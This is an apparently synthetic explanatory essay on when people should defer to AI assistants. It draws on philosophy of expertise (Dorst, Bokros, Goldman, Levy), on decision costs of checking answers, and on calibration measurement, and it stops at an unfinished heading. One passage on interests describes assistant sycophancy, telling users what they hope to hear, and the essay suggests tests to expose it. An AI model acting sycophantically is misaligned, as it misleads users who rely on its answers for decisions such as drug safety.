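Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. They propose that you defer to an expert if, whatever decision you faced, you would rather make it with the expert's probabilities than with your own. Your values stay the same. A patient who dreads surgery takes only the chances of success from the surgeon. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call total trust:

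Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

Here X is anything you might estimate, such as the number of hours a drug stays in the blood. E(X) is the expert's estimate, whatever it turns out to be, and Eπ is yours. If all you learn is that the expert's estimate is at least twelve hours, your own estimate should become at least twelve hours. The formula also covers probabilities, because you can treat a claim as a quantity that equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

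The "at least" allows for modest experts. Suppose you give each of two diagnoses 50%, and you know that the expert will give the first one 90% if it is correct and the second one 80% if that is correct. When you hear that the expert gives the first diagnosis 90%, you can infer with certainty that it is correct. This violates Reflection, because your confidence is now higher than the expert's, but it satisfies total trust. You would also do better betting with the expert's figures than with your original 50%.

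Suppose you are sure that the assistant will put the chance of two drugs interacting badly at 10% or more. If you totally trust it, your own estimate must already be at least 10%, so an estimate of 5% would mean that you don't totally trust it.

The formula has to cover quantities as well as yes-or-no claims, because someone can trust an expert on every yes-or-no claim and still disagree with them about a bet. Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find such a case. The person expects to lose 0.26 on the bet, even though every opinion they think the expert might hold favours taking it.

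Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert to be more accurate than you are on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable, roughly, if people always expect their own estimate to score better on it than any other particular estimate, so nobody expects to gain by misreporting. The best-known measure for probabilities is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), averaged over many claims.

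Dorst and colleagues show that a better expected Brier score is not enough by itself to justify deferring. Suppose an assistant states 99% confidence on fifty common pairs of medicines and gets 45 right, and states 60% on fifty rare pairs and gets 30 right. A user who knows only that the assistant is right 75% of the time could assign that probability to every answer. The user's Brier score would be 0.188, and the assistant's would be lower, and so better, at 0.169. But suppose a mistake would be so harmful that acting on an answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 95% likely to be right. The user would never act. Someone who used the assistant's figures would act on all fifty common pairs and be worse off, because only 90% of those answers are right. An assistant can therefore have a good average score on a benchmark and still give bad advice on the decisions where mistakes are most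 serious.

### Trust within one domain

Total trust in its general form covers every quantity, and nobody should trust an assistant that far. Dorst and colleagues therefore also define a local version, which covers only the quantities that the answer to a particular question would settle. It must hold in both directions, so learning that the expert's estimate is at most t must also bring yours to t or below. Someone can then totally trust an assistant about drug interactions without trusting it about leases.

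Within a domain, total trust is weaker than Reflection even if the expert has no self-doubt. Suppose an assistant reports one of four confidence levels for a claim, and the user knows its record on claims of this kind.

| Stated confidence | How often the assistant states it | How often the claim is then true |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 70% |
| 25% | 60% | About 29% |
| 0% | 10% | 0% |

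40% of the claims are true, so before asking the assistant, the user should give each claim a probability of 40%. The assistant is slightly overconfident in both directions. The user should believe 70% when it states 75%, and 29% when it states 25%, so Reflection fails.

Total trust holds, but with no margin at the 75% and 25% thresholds. The assistant states a probability of 75% or more for 30% of claims, and 22.5% of all claims are both in this group and true. A user who learns only that a claim is in this group should therefore be exactly 75% confident in it. The assistant states 25% or less for the other 70% of claims, and 17.5% of all claims are both in that group and true, which gives exactly 25%. The condition holds easily at the other thresholds.

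Dorst and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that local total trust always means preferring the expert's probabilities for every decision in the domain. The conjecture can be checked for a single claim. The table shows the average winnings from four bets on the claim, for people who take a bet only if they expect to profit given their probability.

| Bet | Using a flat 40% | Using the assistant's figures | Using the corrected figures |
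|---|---|---|---|
| Win $80 or lose $20 | $20.00 | $22.00 | $22.00 |
| Win $73 or lose $27 | $13.00 | $14.40 | $15.70 |
| Win $50 or lose $50 | $0 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Win $28 or lose $72 | $0 | $0.90 | $1.40 |

Relying on the assistant's figures never does worse than relying on the flat 40%, whatever the bet on this claim. Relying on the corrected figures does better still when a bet's break-even point falls between the stated figure and the true one. For example, the last bet is worth taking only if the claim is more than 72% likely. Someone who takes a stated 75% at face value accepts the bet, although the true chance is 70%.

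The Brier scores are 0.240 for the flat 40%, 0.178 for the assistant's figures and 0.176 for the corrected ones, so nearly all of the benefit here comes from using the assistant. Correction matters more if the assistant is badly overconfident, like assistant C in the first section, whose answers were right 90% of the time when it stated 99% and 60% of the time when it stated 90%. Its figures score 0.214, worse than the 0.188 of a user who puts every answer at 75%. Correcting them improves the score to 0.165.

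Related work studies what a forecaster can guarantee to users without knowing what decisions they face. *U-Calibration* (2023) describes a forecasting method that gives every user low regret, whatever their aims. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) calls predictions "trustworthy" if, in the long run, users do about as well with them as with any fixed base rate. This modest standard is comparable to matching the flat 40%, and it doesn't guarantee that the predictions will beat the judgement of a nurse who knows something about the patient.

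### When complete deference is most accurate

Bokros addresses the dispute over preemption by asking when copying an authority's probability maximises your expected accuracy. In this model, an authority on a claim is someone you expect to be more accurate about it than you are. The track-record argument then applies to probabilities too. Complete deference is the most accurate policy if the authority has all your relevant evidence and you are certain that they are superior.

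If you do have such evidence, Bokros accepts the philosopher Adam Elga's proposal that you adopt the probability the authority would have if they had your evidence too. The correction in the worked example can be understood this way. The user knows how often the assistant's 75% claims turn out true, and an assistant that took this into account would have stated 70%. Bokros expects such cases to be very rare, because laypeople seldom know anything relevant that an expert doesn't, and seldom know how the expert would interpret it. They are probably more common with assistants, since patients may not tell the assistant all the relevant facts.

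If you are unsure whether the authority is superior, Bokros recommends a weighted average:

new probability = w × authority's probability + (1 − w) × your own

The weight w is your probability that the authority is superior. Suppose an assistant is 95% confident that two medicines are safe together, your own estimate would have been 60%, and you are 90% sure that the assistant is the better judge. Your confidence that the medicines are safe together should then be 91.5%. People can hardly ever be certain that someone else is the better judge, so they should nearly always give their own view some weight. Bokros concludes that the total evidence view is right in the great majority of cases, although it differs very little from preemption when the expert is well established.

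A single weight can't make the correction in the worked example, however. Moving the user's 40% to the right answer would require giving the assistant's figure a weight of 86% when the assistant states 75%, 72% when it states 25%, and 100% when it states 0% or 100%. The user needs a record of the assistant's accuracy at each level of stated confidence, rather than a general impression of how good it is.

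Bokros also answers the case of the doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Under a rule to defer to anyone you judge superior on a claim, you can either defer or stop judging that person superior. A patient who stops regarding the doctor as superior therefore doesn't break the rule.

### Stakes and the cost of checking

Whether a user should check an answer depends on both how likely it is to be right and what a mistake would cost. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, a mistake costs $500, and a check costs $10 and catches 80% of mistakes.

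- Never checking costs $25 per question on average (5% of $500).
- Always checking costs $15: $10 for the check, plus $5 for the 1% of answers that are wrong and slip through.

Now suppose the assistant's stated confidence separates the answers into two groups. It is right 99% of the time in the first group, which contains 80% of the answers, and 79% of the time in the second. The overall accuracy is still 95%, but the user can now check only the second group. The unchecked answers contribute $4 to the average cost and the checked ones $6.20, for a total of $10.20.

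If a check costs $10, has an 80% chance of catching a mistake, and saves $500 when it catches one, it is worth making whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2.5% (2.5% × 80% × $500 = $10). The user should therefore accept an answer unchecked only if it is at least 97.5% likely to be right. This cut-off is higher when a mistake would cost more.

| Cost of a mistake | Check if the chance of a mistake is above | Never check | Always check | Check only the less reliable group |
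|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 31% | $2.00 | $10.40 | $2.66 |
| $500 | 2.5% | $25.00 | $15.00 | $10.20 |
| $5,000 | 0.25% | $250.00 | $60.00 | $84.00 |

For an assistant with a given record, the right amount of checking ranges from none to constant, depending on how much a mistake would cost. If a mistake costs $5,000, even 99% reliability is not enough to accept its answers unchecked.

A user can rely on calibrated confidence to decide when to stop deferring, provided that the assistant also discriminates between right and wrong answers. If it stated 95% for every answer, it would be calibrated, but with mistakes costing $500 each, the user could do no better than checking every answer at $15 each. Discrimination without calibration can be worse, and in this example overconfidence costs more than underconfidence. If the assistant were overconfident and stated 99.9% for the first group and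 98% for the second, a user who took both figures at face value would check nothing and lose an average of $25 per answer. If it were underconfident and stated 95% and 60%, the same user would check everything, at $15 per answer.

The check also has to catch enough mistakes to justify its cost. Asking the same assistant whether it is sure might catch only 10% of its mistakes. If that took $10 worth of time, doing it for every question would bring the average cost to $32.50, which is more than the cost of never checking.

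The general principle behind these cut-offs is Chow's rule, from 1970. In the version given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), a mistake carries a loss of 1 and declining to answer carries a loss of c, so a program should answer only if the probability that its best answer is right exceeds 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this doesn't require the exact probability. If the cut-off is 80%, the program should answer whether the probability is 88% or 96%. A user making one kind of decision therefore needs accurate confidence only near one cut-off. But an assistant serves people with very different stakes, so its confidence has to be accurate over the whole range.

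Some tests of language models apply the same idea. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, analyses a scoring scheme with a confidence threshold t. A right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

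Checks can also be more or less thorough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a case where finding an error in a draft takes five minutes of checking on average, repairing it takes ten minutes, and missing it loses ten hours. Checking saves time on average only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, someone who knows the true error rate and checks for the best length of time lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts, regardless of how often the AI errs. They would spend about 12 minutes checking if the AI erred in 10% of drafts and under a minute if it erred in 1%. A more accurate AI therefore saves them time but doesn't make the final work more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85% and they stop checking.

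In the same model, someone who thinks the AI's error rate is 1% when it is really 10% appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. Someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes. Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

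### What the models assume

The calculations so far assume that the user's own investigation is a fixed option requiring a fixed amount of effort. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) let the user choose how much to investigate after hearing the advice. They prove that informative advice never makes the final decisions worse on average if there are only two possible states of the world, such as healthy and ill, but with three states it can. In their example, a treatment helps a little in one condition, helps a lot in another and does harm in a third. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip tests that would have improved the decision. The doctor has interpreted the advice correctly and reasonably saved some effort, but Chen and colleagues judge only the quality of the decision, which is what matters to the patient.

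The models of checking also leave out what the user thinks. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that following the more confident of two calibrated opinions can be less accurate than following either one alone. Suppose a nurse and an assistant judge 200 claims. On the first 100, the assistant gives every claim 80%, and 80 are true. The nurse gives 90% to 80 of these claims, of which 72 are true, and 40% to the other 20, of which 8 are true. On the second 100 they swap roles. Both are perfectly calibrated, and each is right about 164 claims. Following the more confident of the two gives 160 right answers, because it accepts the claims that one rates at 80% and the other at 40%, and most of those are false. Someone who knew this from their joint record could get 168 right.

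Peng and colleagues show that if you know only that each source is calibrated, any rule guaranteed to do at least as well as the less accurate source must always follow the same source, except when another is completely certain. Doing better requires sources whose errors are independent, or knowledge of how their judgements are related. This gives some support to deferring to one assistant, but the theorem doesn't show which source to choose.

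People could in principle learn such patterns from experience, but *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows that the best policy may sometimes require trusting a less confident prediction more, which a rational user is unlikely to discover. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study how hard the best policy is to learn. With five levels of confidence of their own and ten of the assistant's, a user may have to learn what to do in fifty situations. Learning is much easier if claims never become less likely to be true as the user's and the assistant's confidence rise, because the user then needs only one cut-off in the assistant's confidence for each of their own five levels. However, the analysis assumes that the user finds out the truth after every decision.

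The biggest assumption is that the user already knows how reliable the assistant is. In the worked example, the user would need to verify roughly 320 claims to which the assistant assigned 75% probability to be reasonably sure that the true figure was nearer 70%. Collecting that many claims would take about 1,300 questions, given how often the assistant states 75%. In Lijo's example, it takes 352 checked drafts with no errors to establish with 95% confidence that checking is no longer worthwhile.

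Ordinary use doesn't produce such a record. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), simulated users learn the truth about the AI only when they verify an answer. Unverified use gives them a noisier and more optimistic impression. So a user who stops checking because the assistant seems reliable also stops collecting the evidence that could show otherwise. If the company replaces the model, even a user with 352 clean drafts has to start again.

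## What a layperson can know about an assistant's reliability

Hardly any users will check 352 drafts or verify the answers to 1,300 questions about medicines. Most have to judge an assistant from whatever else they can observe, often on subjects where they can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Plato raises the same problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one.

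Goldman gave the problem its modern form in 2001, describing a novice who has to decide which of two disagreeing apparent experts to believe without first becoming an expert. Experts can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with their own, but a novice has no opinions on the subject, or doesn't trust them enough to use them. Hardwig had concluded in 1991 that a layperson's trust in experts is at least partly blind. Goldman thought laypeople could sometimes do better, and compared the novice to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

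He lists five kinds of evidence that might serve the same purpose for experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge, interests and biases, and past record. He meant them for choosing between two rival experts. Someone who relies on one assistant usually hears only one answer and has no rival answer to compare it with unless they look for one.

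### Arguments and fluency

A novice can rarely judge an expert's argument directly. Goldman distinguishes "esoteric" statements, which only experts can check, from "exoteric" ones, which a novice can check too. If an assistant explains to patients that one of their medicines slows the breakdown of another, most can't tell whether this is true or whether it would matter at their dose.

A layperson might still learn something from how a debate between experts goes. Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every argument and the other never does, a novice may infer that the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't assess the rebuttals. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign of expertise, and he warns that well-coached witnesses can produce them too. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, gives this kind of evidence almost no weight, because a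 quack may debate as well as a real expert. A novice would need expertise to count only the good objections and correct replies. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

Fluency is even weaker evidence of reliability in an assistant than in a person. Magnus explains that style used to be informative because people tend to pick up some physics while learning to write like a physicist. A language model can acquire the style without learning the physics. An assistant will also usually have a reply to every objection, but a user can see how little this proves by opening a new chat and asking it to argue for the opposite conclusion.

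Laypeople can still reject answers that are obviously wrong. Magnus asked an early version of ChatGPT about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", a term from the philosophy of science, and it replied that the name came from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows no philosophy can see that two of the names don't match. Today's models make far fewer blunders like this, which is an improvement, but it also means that users get fewer warnings and that a larger share of the remaining mistakes are ones only an expert would catch.

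### Agreement from other sources

A layperson can also ask other people, but Goldman warns against simply counting how many agree. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no further evidence. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it once if all four repeat it uncritically from the same source.

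He proves the point with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Let H be the claim, X the event that the first source says yes to it, and Y the event that the second source also says yes. The odds on H after hearing both are:

P(H | X, Y) / P(not H | X, Y) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The first fraction is the odds that the claim is true before you ask anyone. The second is how much more likely the first source is to say yes if the claim is true than if it is false. Only the last fraction concerns the second source, and it is how much more often that source agrees with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

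Suppose a patient thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an assistant answers yes to 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If it answers yes, the odds that the claim is true rise from 1:1 to 4.5:1 (0.9 ÷ 0.2), or a probability of about 82%.

Suppose a second source is as good as the first and conditionally independent of it, meaning that once the truth is fixed, knowing one answer doesn't help you predict the other. The last fraction is then also 4.5, and the odds become 20.25 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If the second source is a copy, it always agrees, so the last fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 82%. If it is partly independent, and agrees in 95% of the cases where the first is right and 60% of those where it is wrong, the last fraction is about 1.58 and the probability rises to about 88%.

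The table shows the same calculation for 400 claims, half of them true. The first assistant says yes to 180 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones.

| Second source | Agrees with the 180 right answers | Agrees with the 40 wrong answers | Probability if it says yes | Probability if it says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equally good | 162 | 8 | 95% | 36% |
| Partly independent | 171 | 24 | 88% | 36% |
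| Copy | 180 | 40 | 82% | Never says no |
| Agrees 80% of the time regardless | 144 | 32 | 82% | 82% |

The source in the last row is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector". It agrees with the first source just as often when the first source is wrong as when it is right, so neither its agreement nor its disagreement is informative. This would be true even if it agreed only 40% of the time. Someone who saw it disagree in one case out of five might still think it was independent.

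A "no" from the partly independent source should lower the patient's confidence as much as a "no" from the independent one, but the partly independent source catches only 16 of the 40 mistakes, compared with 32 for the independent source.

Adding more assistants may not solve this. Suppose half of the first assistant's 40 mistakes come from an error on a widely copied web page, and every other assistant makes those mistakes too. Even if the others caught all the remaining mistakes and agreed with every right answer, unanimous agreement could only raise the probability that an answer is right to 90% (180 ÷ 200). Researchers can measure how often assistants share mistakes.

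Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent sources is not true in general, and gives a qualified defence of deferring to the more widely held view. If people who are good at judging astronomers choose to follow the same one, the size of that following is evidence that the astronomer is reliable. Goldman's formula allows for this, because such followers would be more likely to agree with an astronomer who was right. But the size of an assistant's following is weak evidence of its reliability on drug interactions, since people often choose an assistant because it is free or came with their phone.

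Independence alone isn't enough, either. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén gave a proof that, other things being equal, agreement among experts is more reliable if they decide autonomously. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, shows that the proof works only because it assumes that more and less autonomous groups are equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis. If they are equally likely to agree on a false one instead, the result reverses. Wright thinks autonomy is valuable because experts with different skills and knowledge can catch each other's errors. Ten identical experts who decide separately are more like one person checking the same evidence ten times, and so is one assistant answering the same question in ten new chats.

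Magnus thinks that consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one. The partly independent source in the table suggests that this could be too pessimistic, depending on the numbers. The philosopher John Pollock proposed that novices may assume experts are independent until they have reason to doubt it. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third party. His objection is at least as strong for assistants, given the overlap in training data that Marchal and colleagues describe. A patient who searches the web for confirmation may even land on a page written with the same assistant.

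A human expert's agreement can be further evidence for an assistant's answer even if the expert has already seen that answer. A pharmacist might read the assistant's explanation, look for reasons it could be wrong, and find none that hold up. Goldman counts this kind of critical agreement as partly independent. If the pharmacist agrees after only a glance, the patient still has only the assistant's opinion.

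### Appraisal by people who can judge

Goldman treats credentials, such as a pharmacist's licence, as another form of agreement, in which established experts certify that a trainee has mastered the field's basic methods and facts. The nearest equivalents for an assistant are benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers) and evaluations by outside researchers. These are better than a licence in one respect, because evaluators can ask an assistant thousands of questions, more than a pharmacist's licensing exam contains, and publish the error rate.

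Interpreting the score takes some expertise, though. A pharmacist's exam score is informative because people who can answer the questions can usually do the rest of the job. That may not be true of a model, particularly if the exam questions were in its training data. A company can also advertise the benchmarks on which its model does best. Levy objects to this whole kind of evidence because a novice who needs help choosing experts will also need help choosing people to appraise them. In long-running disputes, both sides can usually produce someone with excellent credentials.

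Credentials also go out of date. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. A benchmark score likewise applies to the version of the model that the evaluators tested.

According to *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, authority on a question depends on whether the expert's view of that question is well founded. Even a current and honest score of 92% in pharmacology doesn't show whether a question about two particular medicines is among the 8% the assistant gets wrong.

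### Interests and the pull towards agreement

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it is common sense to trust the other more. Interests can also distort an opinion without any lying. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that the companies' reports were wrong, because companies may prefer to fund research on drugs they expect to do well. But a reader who knows that a drug company paid for a favourable report can sensibly discount it without knowing any pharmacology.

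The company behind an assistant has interests too, so nobody should rely on its assistant alone to compare its products with a competitor's. The company probably has no stake in whether two particular medicines are safe together, but it does want users to come back, which may lead it to favour an agreeable assistant. The direction of this bias, called sycophancy, depends on who is asking. In the extreme case, an assistant would say yes whenever the user seemed to hope for a yes. It would then be a non-discriminating reflector of the user, and its agreement should not change the user's confidence.

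Laypeople can guard against this bias by leaving their own opinions out of the question. A patient can also ask the question in two new chats, once as if hoping for a yes and once as if hoping for a no. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and the patient has learned not to trust the assistant on this question. Matching answers make this bias a less likely source of error, but both could still be wrong for other reasons.

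Evidence about interests mostly gives people reasons to distrust a source. As Grundmann points out, someone can be honest and impartial without being an expert. It is also hard for outsiders to detect a bias that a whole field shares. The companies that sell assistants have similar commercial aims, so comparing two assistants may not expose a bias that profits both companies. Human advisers have interests too. Pharmacists, for example, may work in shops that sell medicines. Levy observes that scientists depend on grants and care about prestige, so a novice who looks for incentives will find them on every side and will need expertise to judge which ones matter.

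### Track records

Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence of reliability. Novices can check some of that record, even though they couldn't judge the answers when they were given, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can) at another. In his example, only someone with astronomical expertise can now judge a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. A novice who has watched an astronomer get many such predictions right can infer that the astronomer has some special way of knowing, even without learning what it is.

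Repairs work in much the same way, since people who can't fix an air conditioner can still see that it is running again. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands. Goldman adds that a few experts with verified records can lend credibility to many others by training or vouching for them.

A layperson can check many of an assistant's answers by seeing whether they work, such as whether the boiler restarts or the program runs. Asking whether two medicines are safe together is a much poorer test, because there are only two possible answers and one of them is usually right. If five in every hundred pairs that people ask about are dangerous, an assistant that always said they were safe would be right 95% of the time. A patient who asked it about twenty pairs would have a 36% chance of asking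 only about safe ones, and so of never seeing it make a mistake.

A good outcome doesn't always show that the advice was right. Levy notes that if new brake pads work well, the mechanic evidently knows how to fit them, but the old pads may not have needed replacing. Similarly, a letter that persuades a landlord to return a deposit may have misstated the law. Grundmann adds that experts in subjects such as history and philosophy don't generally make predictions, and that in other subjects, often only scientists in a laboratory can check the predictions.

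### Whether the record carries over

A track record is useful only if it is also evidence about answers the user can't check. With people, it is often reasonable to infer that someone who is reliable on the answers we can check is also reliable on the rest. Magnus argues that it would be a coincidence if a source's reliability ended just where one's own knowledge does.

An assistant may tend to be less reliable on subjects its user knows less about. When many people write about a subject, a user is more likely to know something about it, and a model has more text to learn from. Magnus found that ChatGPT could be pretty good on inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, but flatly wrong about the related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of papers.

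The imaginary assistants in the first section were right about 90% of common pairs of medicines and 60% of rare ones. A user who could check only the common pairs would estimate an assistant's reliability at 90%, which is 30 percentage points too high for the rare pairs, where they most need help. Training may widen the gap, because developers can most easily reward a model for right answers they can check, for instance by running a program.

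One way round this is to check a random sample of the assistant's answers. A nurse could randomly pick 30 of its answers about medicines, including rare ones, and look them up in a reliable reference book. If all 30 are right, the nurse can be about 95% confident that the error rate on questions like these is below 10%. To be as confident that the rate is below 1%, the nurse would need about 300 answers without a mistake. This kind of checking is realistic for a hospital but not for most patients.

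An assistant's track record may also no longer apply after the model changes. As Magnus points out, if an embarrassing answer disappears, users can't tell whether the model has improved in general or the company has only corrected that answer.

An assistant's record is some evidence of how reliable a new version will be, since the same company usually builds both by similar methods and tests the new version before releasing it. But a better average can hide new mistakes. A version that answers 93 questions out of 100 correctly instead of 90 may have fixed eight old mistakes and made five new ones. Some updates have also made assistants worse in ways that users noticed. A user who learns of a change should therefore check a few answers again, starting with the kind that matters most.

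### The sceptical reply

Levy argues that criteria like Goldman's can't do what Goldman wanted. People do use them, but only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust its professors, and someone who trusts a television channel will trust the experts it presents. Both are relying on credentials, and nothing about that method shows whose initial trust was well placed.

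To do more than this, a novice would have to settle questions that require expertise. For example, scientists rely on one another's results, and how much reliance is healthy differs between computational linguists and glaciologists. A layperson who tries to judge whether a scientific consensus is independent enough makes the same mistake as an expert who pronounces on someone else's field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Levy concludes that we can give novices little useful advice about choosing experts. Watson (2025) also argues, in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, that the public is not equipped to judge disagreements between experts.

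Levy would work on institutions instead. As societies grew larger and more anonymous, buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation, so people developed trade associations, stock exchanges and government regulation. Levy wants similar institutions for information, so that signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability, but concedes that they will be hard to build without giving governments or companies too much power.

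Grundmann is less sceptical but also starts from an institution. In his view, laypeople should trust science to select competent people through training, open competition and criticism, and then believe what most scientists in the field agree on. They should withdraw this trust if they learn that science has stopped working properly in some area, as it did under Lysenkoism, the Soviet campaign against genetics.

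The sceptical argument is strongest where somebody is trying to mislead the novice. Many of Levy's examples come from disputes about climate change and COVID-19, in which well-qualified dissenters can match almost every sign of expertise. By contrast, few people are campaigning to convince patients that two particular medicines are safe together, and a patient can compare the assistant's answer with the leaflet in the packet without claiming expertise in pharmacology. Levy also doubts that track records can settle live disputes, because if they could, people would already have used them. This is plausible for the climate change dispute, but not for a model released last month, because people have had little time to check its record.

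Levy seems right that the criteria only extend existing trust. A patient who checks an answer against the leaflet is relying on the regulator that approved it. Someone who checks the same answer against an online forum follows the same procedure, but might become more confident of something false.

Relying on institutions is also difficult, because those for assistants are much less developed than those for pharmacists. Grundmann's reasons for trusting scientists extend to independent researchers who test a company's model and publish what they find, but not to the model itself, because no scientific community selected it and outsiders often can't examine how the company built it. Believing those researchers is still deference, but other experts can check their work and object if it is bad. Goldman similarly ended his paper by asking what kinds of intermediaries could make novices' trust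 in experts more justified and less blind.

An AI assistant's equivalent of a pharmacist's licence would have to state which version evaluators had tested and on which subjects, and it would have to lapse when the company changed the model. A patient could then defer to the assistant about drug interactions because competent people had tested that version on the subject, rather than because it had been right about something unrelated, such as a boiler.

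## Measurements of calibration

Evaluators who test a version of an assistant can publish both its error rate and how closely its confidence matched its accuracy. Users need the second measurement to decide which answers to check.

### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, evaluators ask a model many questions with known answers, record its confidence in each answer, and sort the answers into groups by confidence. In each group they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, ignoring their direction and giving larger groups more weight. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

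ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence in group b − accuracy in group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and n is the total number of answers. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 | 4 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 | 3 |
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 | 1 |
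| 30% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 10 | 1 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 9 points. The assistant's average confidence is 77% and its accuracy is 70%, so it is overconfident by 7 points overall. This is lower than the ECE because the assistant is underconfident in the 30% group, which cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

The ECE depends on how evaluators draw the groups. If they merged the bottom two, the new group's average confidence and accuracy would both be 50%, so its gap would be zero and the ECE would fall to 7, although no answer had changed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer the Brier score partly because it needs no groups.

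The ECE also does not measure discrimination, and would be zero if the assistant had stated 70% for all 100 answers. Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The assistant in the table scores 0.69.

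### Stated confidence, token probabilities and refusals

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. Researchers with enough access can also use the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to the letter B can serve as its confidence in answer B. Companies often withhold these probabilities. Most people who ask an assistant about two medicines see no figure, and can only notice whether it hedges, with a word such as "probably", or declines to answer.

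A model's stated confidence can be much less informative than its token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does.

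*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models had well-calibrated internal information about whether an answer was right, but that this information was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal information substantially reduced calibration error. Some overconfidence therefore seems to be a failure of reporting, which a company might be able to fix without teaching the model new facts.

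### How training changes calibration

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that three strong language models of the time, T5, BART and GPT-2, gave poorly calibrated probabilities when answering questions.

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got better results with larger models. One of their measures, P(True), is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. Another, P(IK), is the probability that the model knows the answer, which they usually computed with a small classifier added to the model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes the findings as showing that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers.

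OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that a model's calibration can get worse during training. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which it learned to predict text. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for the responses they want. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the report's charts.

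Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining favours calibration. The less probability a model gives to the text that comes next, the more pretraining penalises it. A model that consistently gave its favoured continuations too much probability could reduce this penalty by lowering those probabilities, so training tends to remove the error. Reinforcement learning has a different goal and need not preserve calibration. The argument covers only a weak form of calibration, at a single cut-off, but it fits the GPT-4 charts.

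### Why guessing pays

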